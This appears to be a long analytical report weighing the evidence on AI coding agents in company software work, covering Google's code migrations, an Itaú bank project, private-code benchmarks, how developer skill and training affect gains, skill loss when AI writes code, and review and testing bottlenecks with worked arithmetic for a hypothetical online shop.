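Google has reported large savings on migrations, in which developers move existing code to a new version, library or format. In one type, developers changed identifiers from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. A signed 32-bit number can't go above 2,147,483,647, so a system that numbers its records this way can run out of identifiers. An earlier migration of one such identifier, done by hand, took about two years.

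Ziftci and colleagues built a system that did most of this work overnight. It searched an index of Google's code for every reference to the identifier, including indirect ones up to five steps away. A model then rewrote the affected files, and the system discarded any version that didn't compile or failed a test. Developers inspected the remaining changes, and the owners of the code had to approve them.

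Over twelve months, three developers used the system for 39 migrations. The model generated 74% of the 595 code changes and 69% of the edits, measured in characters. Developers corrected more than half of the model's changes, so only 36% of all changes were entirely its work. People wrote the quarter of the changes that the model didn't generate, and code owners oversaw the gradual launch of the two largest migrations.

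The developers estimated that the system halved the total time. They had not tracked their hours and had helped shape the tool, so the figure is uncertain. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a wider set of projects in which Google defined success as saving at least half the time. Google based most estimates for the completed projects on records of earlier migrations. Engineers still reviewed all the code and added missing tests.

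Google reports a larger gain from using a multi-agent AI system to move machine-learning models from TensorFlow, an older framework, to JAX. The work was 6.4 to 8 times as fast as by hand, or 84% to 88% less time (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*). Line-by-line translation doesn't work because JAX handles data so differently, and ordinary agents invented functions and produced code that didn't build.

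The researchers therefore split the work. A conventional program mapped which parts of the code depended on which, and a planning agent turned the map into small steps, each with a condition for success. Other agents carried out the steps, starting with parts that didn't depend on any unmigrated code. They followed playbooks of rules and examples, which Gemini drafted from as few as two finished migrations and an engineer checked. Where no tests existed, the system searched for the inputs on which the old and new versions differed most.

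*Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes AI assistance cutting several months of engineering work to a few weeks, followed by expert review. It isn't clear whether the speedup of 6.4 to 8 times includes that review, and it seems to leave out the cost of building the system. Google can spread that cost over thousands of models, and because it sells Gemini, it also benefits from good results.

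Changes like these suit agents because people have to explain the job only once and a program can check each result. If an attempt fails, the system can discard it and easily try again. Unusual feature requests suit agents less well because someone must describe each one from scratch and judge the result by hand.

The number of similar changes also matters. If setting up the instructions and checks takes 40 hours, and each change then takes one hour instead of two, the team breaks even after 40 changes. Google had hundreds of changes to make, but a company with ten should probably make them by hand or with an ordinary agent.

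Some repetitive changes don't need a language model. When Google adapted its software to Arm processors, most of the 38,000 commits were small changes to build, test and configuration files, as Techzine reports in *Google migrates billions of lines of code to Arm*. Teams had expected trouble with subtle differences between the chips, according to Google Cloud. An automation system called Rosie generated, tested and submitted thousands of the commits. If a fixed rule can describe the change, a script is cheaper and more predictable than an agent.

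These cases show that an agent can work well in a huge codebase. They are weaker evidence about neglected codebases, because Google's code has a complete index, many automated tests and owners who answer questions. Even at Google, tests that were already failing for other reasons held up some correct changes.

### One engineer instead of four

Few companies have Google's tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) covers a more typical setting, the large Brazilian bank Itaú. The bank needed a digital signature service for people without an account, and had planned for four engineers to build it in six three-week sprints. One experienced engineer with AI agents finished it in three sprints, in August and September 2025.

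That is half the planned calendar time and an eighth of the planned engineering time. But the plan was generous, because it allowed six sprints for five features. The same team had previously delivered four or five features every four sprints, so the project should have taken four to five sprints. By that standard, the engineer saved 25% to 40% of the calendar time, and the project took a seventh to a fifth of the usual engineering time. The gain is still very large, but it comes from a single project on which the engineer also collected the data. Other staff checked accessibility and approved each release.

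Much of the code was also new. The engineer built four small services and a user interface, then connected them to the bank's existing systems. Those old systems caused the most frequent kind of rework, because nobody had documented what they required of other software. When the engineer's specification left out one of these requirements, the agent's code violated it, and the repair took longer than writing a fuller specification would have. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can build on top of old systems, but weaker evidence that they can safely change the old code itself.

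### Benchmarks on company code

Most coding benchmarks use public projects, which models may have seen in training. *SWE-Bench Pro* therefore includes private code from 18 startups. Its tasks are longer than usual, requiring changes to an average of 107 lines across four files.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that models did worse on private code than on public code when the benchmark launched in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. The private set has only 276 tasks, so Claude's smaller drop could be chance. The private code comes from startups and is unlikely to be very old, so the drop is better evidence about unfamiliar code than about legacy code.

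Those scores are now out of date. By August 2026, scores on the leaderboard had roughly tripled, partly for reasons other than better models, according to Hanks's *SWE-bench Pro*. OpenAI had also audited the public tasks and stopped recommending the benchmark. Scores were still lower on the private code in September 2026, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, but the newest models had no standardized result on the public tasks. The benchmark therefore can't show how much worse current agents do on private code than on public code.

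*SaaSBench* (2026) tests how well agents handle another feature of company software, its many connected parts. Its 30 tasks involve eight programming languages, six databases and 13 frameworks. The best agents had more trouble configuring the parts and making them work together than writing the code for any one of them. This fits Itaú's experience, where the serious mistakes happened at the connections between systems.

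### An order of work for an old system

Suppose a new tax law forces the online shop to rewrite its old invoice export, which has no tests and whose author has left.

The shop should first record what the export does now. An agent can write a program that feeds last year's orders through the old code and saves every invoice as the expected result. The sample should include refunds, foreign customers and incomplete addresses. Someone from accounting then has to check the odd results, because otherwise the tests will count old mistakes as correct. The shop should also repair any tests that already fail in the surrounding code before an agent starts, or it won't be able to tell old failures from new ones.

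Next, the shop should write down what neither the code nor the tests can show, such as the deal on delivery charges and the file format that the accounting program accepts. The people most likely to know are in accounting and customer service. The experiments on instruction files found little effect on whether agents succeed, but such files may help keep the code in order. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Code complexity rose by 53% in projects without shared AI instructions and by 27% in those with them. Careful teams may be more likely to write instructions, so the files may not be the cause of the difference. The paper also reports that companies never updated 74% of their AI configuration files, so the shop should make someone responsible for keeping its rules current.

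Only then should the agent change the export, one small part at a time. An ordinary code-analysis tool can list which parts depend on which, and the agent can start with those that depend on nothing else, such as the routine that rounds amounts. Each step should leave the program working and all tests passing. The tax changes should come last, as separate steps, so that any difference between old and new invoices before then is a mistake. Before the law takes effect, the shop can run both versions on live orders, with the new tax rules switched off, and send customers only the old version's invoices. It should keep the old export until the new one has matched it through at least one month-end, when rare cases such as corrections and bulk invoices tend to appear.

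## Judge how much depends on the developer

The plan for the old invoice export needs people who can spot a wrong invoice, remember a deal on delivery charges and tell a safe change from a risky one. A developer who can't do these things might get far less from an agent. If so, a company could get more from a tool it already has by training people or giving them different work.

Many people claim that AI helps weaker developers most, because it supplies knowledge they lack. Many others claim that it helps stronger developers most, because they know what to ask for and when to reject the answer. There is evidence for both claims, partly because studies measure different skills and different kinds of gain.

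### Four kinds of skill

- General experience is what a developer knows about programming in any project, such as how to design a database or trace a fault.
- Knowledge of the codebase covers where things are in one particular system, and why.
- Practice with AI tools includes knowing how to describe a task to an agent and which tasks it tends to get wrong.
- Judgement means deciding what is worth building and whether a finished change is good enough to accept.

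A programmer with 20 years' experience who has just joined the shop may have excellent judgement and still not know why the invoice export leaves out some charges. Researchers seldom measure these skills directly. They use records such as job grade, years at the company or past commits, which reflect several skills at once.

### Large percentages on small numbers

In the three company trials of autocomplete, Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it. The companies assigned access at random, so the result can't be explained by keener beginners choosing the tool. But the average gain of 26% was uncertain, and a difference between two groups of developers within the sample is even harder to measure.

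Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitHub. They sorted developers into four groups by how many commits each had made before adopting a supervised agent. The last column of the table shows each group's starting level multiplied by its percentage gain.

| Activity before the agent | Commits per week | Percentage gain | Extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.4 | +217% | 0.9 |
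| Second quarter | 1.5 | +113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | +79% | 3.3 |
| Highest quarter | 20.7 | +62% | 12.8 |

The least active developers had by far the largest percentage gain, but they only went from 0.4 commits a week to about 1.3. The most active developers added roughly 13 a week, more than two-thirds of all the extra commits in the table. The estimate of 13 is probably too high, because the busiest people in that group are likely to have smaller percentage gains than the others in it, but even half of that would be the largest increase of the four groups. With autocomplete, the least active quarter also had a larger percentage gain than the most active quarter (85% versus 21%) but added fewer commits (about 0.8 a week versus 5).

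A company that pays the same for every licence should care more about how much extra work each developer produces than about the percentage gain. It should also be wary of treating activity as skill, because an expert who works mostly on private code and publishes an occasional fix would be in the lowest quarter for activity.

### Evidence that experience pays

The economist Suproteem Sarkar studied the coding agent that Cursor released in November 2024. The study used the release as a natural experiment and covered 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations, according to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. Organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the release. Developers accepted the agent's code 6% more often for each standard deviation of extra experience, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's own account.

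LeadDev reports that nearly two-thirds of first messages to the agent were requests to write code, but experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation.

This supports the second claim less than it seems to. The 39% is an average for whole organisations, so it doesn't show that their senior developers gained more than their junior ones. Developers could accept more code because they give better instructions, but also because their tasks are easier or they check the code less carefully.

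In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) measured output by developers' experience. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions. Its examples of human code were mainly functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For the AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and another write new code from the description. They then applied the program to public GitHub projects from 2019 to 2024, including those of 100,097 developers in the United States.

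By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the American developers' functions. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. The researchers compared each developer's output across quarters and estimated that going from no AI to the 29% average led to 3.6% more commits. The estimated increase was 6.2% for experienced developers, while early-career developers had no significant increase despite using AI more.

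Daniotti and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but they didn't test this. Beginners may still have gained something, even though the study found "no significant increase" for them. The program sometimes mislabels code, which makes all the estimated gains too small. If it mislabels beginners' code more often, it could hide a gain for them. Developers may also use AI more in quarters when they have more to do. The data end before supervised agents became widely available, so they mostly cover autocomplete and chat.

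### Who gained most at Microsoft

With the command-line agents of 2026, junior engineers and senior managers at Microsoft had the largest percentage gains in merged pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's own weeks and found that mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none.

The pattern was the same for years at the company. Engineers who had been there for 5 to 15 years merged 21.5% more, and both newer and longer-serving colleagues had larger increases. The estimate for people in their first year was especially large, but some of it may reflect settling in, since new hires merge more code each month even without the tool. The researchers excluded only people with less than six months at the company.

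The groups may differ in the work they do with agents rather than in how well they use agents, and the study can't separate the two. The gains are also percentages, so a manager who rarely writes code could have a large gain from very few extra pull requests.

Some of the engineers expected senior developers to benefit most. In a survey after an internal event on agents, one wrote that the tools suit people who can divide work into small pieces and review the results, and doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use them equally well. The number of merged pull requests doesn't support that doubt, but it doesn't measure the quality of the juniors' code.

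Maier and colleagues combined 14 studies and found no significant difference in gain between students and experienced developers, though there were too few studies to detect a moderate difference. Years of experience are therefore a poor basis for deciding who should get a licence.

### Experts in their own code

An expert in a codebase has less time to save. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. The developers also said their experience made it difficult for AI to help them, according to the trial's list of likely causes, which Willison reproduces.

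Suppose a change to the shop's order history takes the developer who wrote that code 2 hours, with or without an agent. A newcomer needs 8 hours by hand and 4 with the agent. The agent doubles the newcomer's speed, but the original developer is still twice as fast. Giving the job to the newcomer now takes 2 extra hours instead of 6, which is valuable when the original developer is ill, busy or about to retire.

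The comparison assumes that the newcomer's change is correct. An agent can find every file that mentions orders, but a rule that nobody wrote down won't be in those files, and the newcomer won't know it. Talking to the expert for ten minutes before starting could prevent a faulty release.

### Does practice pay?

People who use AI regularly often do better with it. In *Echoes of AI*, habitual users had an average speedup of 55.9% when they built the recipe feature, while the median time saving for everyone who used AI was 30.7%. The difference between these figures doesn't measure what practice adds, because one is an average and the other a median, and because people chose for themselves whether to become habitual users.

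That choice can make practice look useful even when nobody learns anything. Suppose 100 developers try an agent. It saves 40% of the time for 50 of them, whose work suits it, and nothing for the other 50, who soon give up. A year later, the regular users still save 40% and the others save nothing. Training wouldn't help the others, because the difference lies in their work, but a manager comparing the two groups might conclude that they need it.

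Practice made little visible difference in METR's first trial, even when Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI. But most of the developers had already used language models for tens to hundreds of hours, so the trial provides little evidence about complete beginners. The GitHub evidence from late 2025 also suggests that gains are rising mainly because models are improving, rather than because developers are learning to use them better.

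Experience with one tool may not carry over to the next. Microsoft engineers who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI, but then had 12% to 15% lower odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this was because they had a familiar alternative to go back to.

Colleagues seem to matter more. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were 216% higher when over a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used it than when none had, and the odds of then using it regularly were 66% higher. This may be because people learn from each other, or because similar people work in the same departments. Either way, letting developers watch each other work with an agent is easy to try.

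Trials of formal training would be the best evidence, but the closest ones involve students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 572 students learned some Esperanto. Some had ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with brief advice on using it to learn, and the rest could only browse the web. In another trial, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering, and some of those with an AI assistant also got a structured method for writing prompts. These trials test whether advice helps people learn a subject, so they can't show whether a course would help professional developers ship more software.

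Even a small expected gain can justify a training course. Two days of training take 16 hours, or about 0.9% of a working year of 1,800 hours. A lasting 1% improvement in productivity would make up for that time within a year, leaving aside the course fee. A company could never detect so small an effect among its own developers, so it would have to decide without proof.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

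Using AI at work could also weaken the skills people need to direct it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio, without help from AI.

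The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper reports this as 17%, which matches the averages of 50% and 67% in Anthropic's summary. Scores were lower with AI at every level of programming experience. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

The people without AI also lost little time. They took about 25 minutes and the AI group took about 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time limit may make the benefit of AI look smaller than it was, since 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it.

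The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
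| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took 13% longer than those who had it write everything. If the same held at work, learning the library would take little extra time. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the library.

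Several other trials, reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), found different average effects but a similar split by how people used AI. In one, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for explanations. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The comparisons between types of request have the same flaw, because participants chose what to ask for.

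The programming studies in Maier and colleagues' meta-analysis show no clear effect of AI on exam results. Across 10 studies with 1,069 school and university students, the average effect was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The effect depended most on whether students could use AI in the exam itself, as they could in three of the studies. An exam taken with AI measures what a student can produce with help, so the average doesn't measure learning alone.

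None of this shows that a professional's skills decline after a year of working with agents. Shen and Tamkin studied people using a chatbot for one hour with one library. They expect agents to reduce learning more, because agents require less thought from the user, but they didn't test one. For now, the risk is clearest for people working with something new, as junior developers do most of the time.

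### Work in unfamiliar languages

Developers don't always need to learn a technology before they use it. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 GitHub users for 28 months and identified the programming language of each of the 57 million files those users changed. They compared users who began using Claude Code between April and September 2025 with those who began later.

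In the month developers adopted the tool, the number of languages they each used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About 1.2 of the languages were new to the developer, roughly four times the normal rate. The increase then shrank but lasted for months. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers excluded commits that named Claude as a co-author, although developers can leave that label off.

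Among equally active developers, specialists, who had worked in few languages, started two to three times as many new ones as developers who had worked in many. General activity can't easily explain this difference, but the specialists had more languages left to try.

The timing is harder to interpret, because someone who has already decided to write an app in the language Rust may install Claude Code for that reason, and the tool may only have made the work easier. An average of 0.9 languages also means that many developers wrote no code in some months, so part of the jump reflects people becoming active again. Quispe and Xu therefore don't present their estimates as proof that the agent caused the increase.

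They also claim only that the developers produced code in more languages, not that they learned those languages. A Python programmer may be able to direct an agent that writes Rust and confirm that the program does what it should. Finding out why the program occasionally loses data takes a different skill, and the Trio experiment suggests people are least likely to pick up that skill while AI writes the code.

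### Which skills become scarcer

Better models seem to replace the part of general experience that consists of remembering things, such as a language's syntax or the right library call. They also replace the part of codebase knowledge that an agent can find by searching. Some practice with AI tools probably loses value too, because tricks for working around one model's weakness are useless with a new model that doesn't have that weakness.

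A developer's judgement matters more as writing code takes less time. For example, two developers might each need 4 hours to write a change by hand. The first needs another hour to decide what to build and check the result, while the second does this equally well in half an hour. Without AI, they take 5 hours and 4.5 hours, so the second is 11% faster. If an agent cuts the writing time to half an hour for both, they take 1.5 hours and 1 hour, so the second is 50% faster.

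Unwritten knowledge of the codebase becomes more valuable for the same reason, at least until someone writes it down, and so does the ability to find faults. That ability may also become scarcer if junior developers get less practice.

This argument rests on arithmetic, since no study has measured what good judgement adds to the gain from an agent. It would also weaken if models became reliable at checking their own work, because the second developer would then save less time. Deciding what to build should stay valuable for longer, since it depends on what customers want and what the business can afford, and an agent often can't learn either from the code.

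## Find out whether review, testing or team organisation is the limit

A skilled developer with a good agent may finish a change in an hour and then wait four days for a colleague to review it. Chen and Stratton's data suggest that review is a common bottleneck, but their figures are averages across hundreds of companies, and a particular team's slowest stage could just as well be testing, deployment or deciding what to build. Speeding up any stage but the slowest will do little for customers.

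### Time every stage from issue to release

The online shop can find its own limit, mostly with records it already has.

1. Collect the dates. Take the issues the team finished in the three months before it adopted the tool and those it finished in the latest three months. For each, note when the team agreed to the work, when a developer started, when the pull request opened and when a reviewer first responded, then the dates of approval, merge and release.

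2. Separate working from waiting. The dates show how long a stage lasted, but not how long anyone worked on it, so have developers log their working time for two weeks. If a three-day review contains 40 minutes of reading, faster reading won't help much.

3. Look at the slow cases as well as the typical ones. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, studied two busy open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang. Since the start of 2025, the median pull request that got merged took about a day or less, but the slowest tenth took more than two weeks.

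4. Count the work waiting at each stage every Friday. A security check that always takes two days delays every change, but it isn't the limit if it clears as many changes as arrive. The limit is where the queue keeps growing. The dates from step 1 can hide this, because they leave out work that is still stuck.

5. Test the diagnosis. Give the suspected stage more people or time for a few weeks. If the team doesn't finish more features, the limit is probably somewhere else.

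| Where work piles up | Likely limit | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed issues that nobody has started | Writing code | Whether reviews and meetings fill the developers' day |
| Pull requests with failing checks | Testing | Whether the failures are real faults or unreliable tests |
| Pull requests without a first response | Review | Whether a few people do most of the reviewing |
| Pull requests that go back and forth | Unclear requirements | Whether author and reviewer agree on the purpose |
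| Merged changes that customers don't have yet | Deployment | Manual approvals and fixed release dates |
| Nowhere, and developers run out of agreed work | Deciding what to build | Who can approve an issue, and how often they do |

The limit can move within months. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, uses newer company data covering 22 million runs from August 2026. It reports that automated checks had become faster and failed less often since the start of the year, yet most teams weren't shipping any faster. Activity on feature branches had grown by 40%, compared with 17% on the main branch. For many of these teams, unfinished work now seems a bigger problem than broken builds.

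### A team that writes 30% more but reviews only 10% more

Suppose the shop's developers used to open 20 pull requests a week and review 20, with 10 waiting at any time. With agents they open 26, but they can review only 22.

| Weeks after adoption | Opened that week | Reviewed that week | Waiting at the end | Wait for a new pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 working days |
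| 1 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 3 days |
| 4 | 26 | 22 | 26 | 6 days |
| 8 | 26 | 22 | 42 | 10 days |
| 12 | 26 | 22 | 58 | 13 days |

The wait for review, in days, is the number of pull requests in the queue divided by the number the team reviews per day. The team writes six more changes a week, but only two of them reach customers, so output rises by 10%, from 20 changes a week to 22. The other four join the queue, where they become harder to merge as the main codebase changes.

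The shop could fix this easily if its developers can review each other's work. Suppose a change takes 5 hours to write with an agent and 1 hour to review. The team now spends 130 hours a week writing and 22 reviewing. If it moved just over 3 hours from writing to reviewing, it could write and review about 25 changes a week, raising its gain from 10% to 27%. This won't work if only two people know the payment code and both are already busy.

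Reviews of AI-written code may also take more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written than others spent on the same code without the label.

A real review queue rarely grows for ever, sometimes because reviewers stop reading carefully. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. 47% said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval,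 they don't want a review". The shop should therefore also track how many faults people find after a merge. If the queue shrinks while that number rises, the team hasn't removed the limit.

### Smaller changes and stronger tests

A reviewer can keep a small change in mind, and the team can undo it without losing much else. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of respondents said complaints about large changes had become more common since AI, while 13% said they had become less common. In vLLM and SGLang, the median merged change added about 20 lines and touched two files. That may help explain why typical waits stayed short while monthly merges grew about twentyfold. But each project also gained roughly ten more active contributors every month, and Li and colleagues had no comparison group.

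Splitting work can backfire if a developer cuts one feature into five pieces that make sense only together, because the reviewer is interrupted five times and still has to understand the whole. Each piece should work on its own. For example, the developer could first submit the routine that collects a customer's orders, then the button that calls it.

Automated tests save review time when they catch a fault before a colleague opens the change. A team can require every check to pass before an author asks for review, and 41% of respondents had used that rule or seen others use it. Poor testing seems to be an old problem, since as many respondents said that pull requests without adequate evidence of testing had become more common as said they had become less common.

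Tests protect only the behaviour they cover. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Agents can also build on faults left by earlier changes, so the tests for those changes need to run again. If the full suite takes three hours, adding more tests may create a new queue of changes waiting to be tested.

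### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer could ease the shortage because it can comment on a pull request within minutes. Whether it helps depends on how many faults it misses and how much of people's time it takes.

In the largest test of missed faults, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 bugs in public projects to the pull requests that introduced them. They then had agents review those pull requests without telling the agents about the bugs. Claude Opus 5, running in Copilot CLI, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

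Results dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 bugs from a company's private code. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, and the models could not have seen the code in training. The researchers did this work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That result partly follows from how they built the test. Human reviewers had already caught half the bugs, so all of those count towards the combined figure. The agent caught 64.2% of the half that people had missed, which is still useful.

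The test doesn't count false alarms, which can create a lot of extra work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs but wrongly rejected 14% to 16% of correct programs. If one program in ten has a bug, at these rates the reviewers would correctly reject about 10 of every 100 programs and wrongly reject another 13 or 14.

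Few studies measure both people's time and the faults they miss. Yang and colleagues summarise one controlled study that did. AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues, but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. The study probably used weaker models than today's, so it is better evidence of how people react to AI comments than of what current models can find.

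Company experiments disagree on whether AI tools shorten code review. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports an A/B test with over 200 engineers, run by the developers of that review tool, which found shorter reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) puts the reduction at 23% per pull request. A shorter review is an improvement only if it lets through no more faults. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI tool proposed code to resolve reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw these proposals spent 5.5% longer on each change because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the proposals for reviewers and showed them only to the author of the change.

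The agent would write about six comments on each of the shop's 26 weekly pull requests, or 156 comments a week. If checking each one takes two minutes, that is more than 5 hours of work, and the team was short of only 4 hours of review. AI review would cost less than $80 a week but could still make the queue grow faster.

The author should therefore run the AI review and deal with its comments before asking a colleague to review the code. When naming the two most helpful practices other than AI review, respondents to Newman and colleagues most often included self-review before submission, by hand or with AI. Using AI for review was not enough by itself. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers had the most reason to try it.

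A prompt that encouraged the agent to explore more also raised bug detection by up to 5.8% at 10% higher cost, while using several agents raised it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

### Match the effort to the risk and explain the purpose

Reviewers can save time by reading a new payment rule closely and a corrected label quickly. In the survey, 36% said they now do more such risk assessment. The shop could require two reviewers for changes to payments, customer data or the database, and allow one quick approval for changes to text and colours. AI reviewers are weaker on large changes, changes that mix code, tests and settings, and bugs that depend on code elsewhere, so those deserve more human attention.

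This approach fails when people judge risk by the wrong signs, such as the size of a change. A one-line change can expose every customer's address. Reviewers also used to trust colleagues with a good record, but one interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get, because nobody knows how closely the author has read it.

A clear specification saves time for the developer, who knows what to ask the agent for, and for the reviewer, who can compare the result with the request instead of guessing what it was meant to do. For the spreadsheet button, the developer could specify in two sentences that the file must include refunds and leave out cancelled orders. 26% of respondents chose more context about the author's intent as one of their two most helpful practices.

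Longer descriptions of code changes aren't necessarily clearer. Among respondents, 47% said descriptions lacked context less often than before, while 20% said this happened more often. Yet 42% said they spent extra time understanding poorly explained changes more often, while 25% said they did so less often. AI can describe every edited file without explaining the reason for the edits, and a misleading description can deceive AI reviewers as well as human ones. Developers should write the purpose of their changes themselves and be able to defend it.

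### Release changes sooner

If the shop releases every Monday, a merged change waits half a week on average. Daily releases would cut the wait to half a day and make it easier to find which change caused a fault. They won't increase the number of features unless preparing a release takes up developers' time or limits how much each release can include.

More frequent releases can also cause more failures. In an invented example from DORA, a company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, while the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure stops the service for 4 hours at $100,000 an hour, so the yearly cost of downtime rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. In another of DORA's examples, six extra features bring in almost $1 million, so the added failures would cancel out about a third of that. The shop can limit the damage by releasing each new version to a few customers first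 and restoring the old one automatically if errors rise.

### Will better models remove the limit?

Someone could object that this effort goes into a temporary problem. On the public bugs, the detection rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, released about five months later. Some companies already do without human review of code. For example, Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid it. If agents soon find nearly all the faults that people find, a larger team of reviewers will have been a poor investment.

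The objection is probably right about much of the line-by-line reading, though the results on private code suggest that this change will take longer inside companies. It is weaker on the rest of a reviewer's job. An agent may confirm that the export omits cancelled orders, but someone at the shop has to decide whether customers want them left out, and answer to any customer whose accounts are wrong as a result. Among reviewers, 71% say they now focus more on design and purpose, and 14% disagree. The security organisation OWASP and the Debian project require a person to review every pull request.

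Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, written by the founder of a company that sells development tools, predicts that the bottleneck will move to deciding what to build once checking and release keep up with coding. That is plausible, and it is a reason to spend money now on good tests and clear specifications, which will still help if agents do all the reading, rather than on a special review department, which might not.

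### What better-organised teams have in common

DORA based its description of AI as an amplifier on the 2025 survey by DeBellis and colleagues. In that survey, greater use of AI was associated most strongly with higher individual effectiveness and second most strongly with less stable software. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, summarises this in *DORA 2025* as higher throughput, often with a loss of stability, and told TechTarget that the numbers were "not a huge improvement".

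DORA associates better returns with clear workflows and a good internal platform, meaning shared tools that let developers build, test and release software without asking another team. It recommends small batches of work, strong version control and automated tests to limit the instability. According to a summary by the newsletter writer Sev, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (2026), AI use was associated with worse performance in teams that paid little attention to users.

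These are the latest DORA survey results, and Harvey still presents them in his talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), where he also names code review as a bottleneck. The results are correlations between people's answers. A cheerful respondent may give high marks to both the platform and the effect of AI, and a company that can afford a good platform can probably afford experienced engineers too. The shop therefore can't use the survey to work out how much it would gain by building a platform. DORA also belongs to Google, which sells AI and cloud services.

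DORA reasonably expects productivity to dip at first while people learn the tools and adapt their tests and approvals. But it also says nobody can predict how deep or long the dip will be, so a manager could blame the dip for any disappointing result. The shop should set a date in advance, perhaps six months away, by which the review queue must have stopped growing.

Atlassian's surveys also suggest that organisational inefficiencies waste developers' time even as AI saves them time (Atlassian, 2025). Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them any time rose from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025. Changes in the questions or respondents may explain part of this jump. Atlassian sells Rovo Dev, an AI tool for coding and review, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need AI at more stages of development.

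### Roll the tool out through colleagues

How people adopt a tool also affects where queues form. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill et al. found that coworkers' use of Copilot CLI was a better predictor of who would try it than seniority or years at the company. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 82% higher if their direct manager had recently used it, and 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people they regularly exchanged reviews with had. If 5% of engineers would otherwise try it in a week, an 82% increase in the odds raises that to about 9%.

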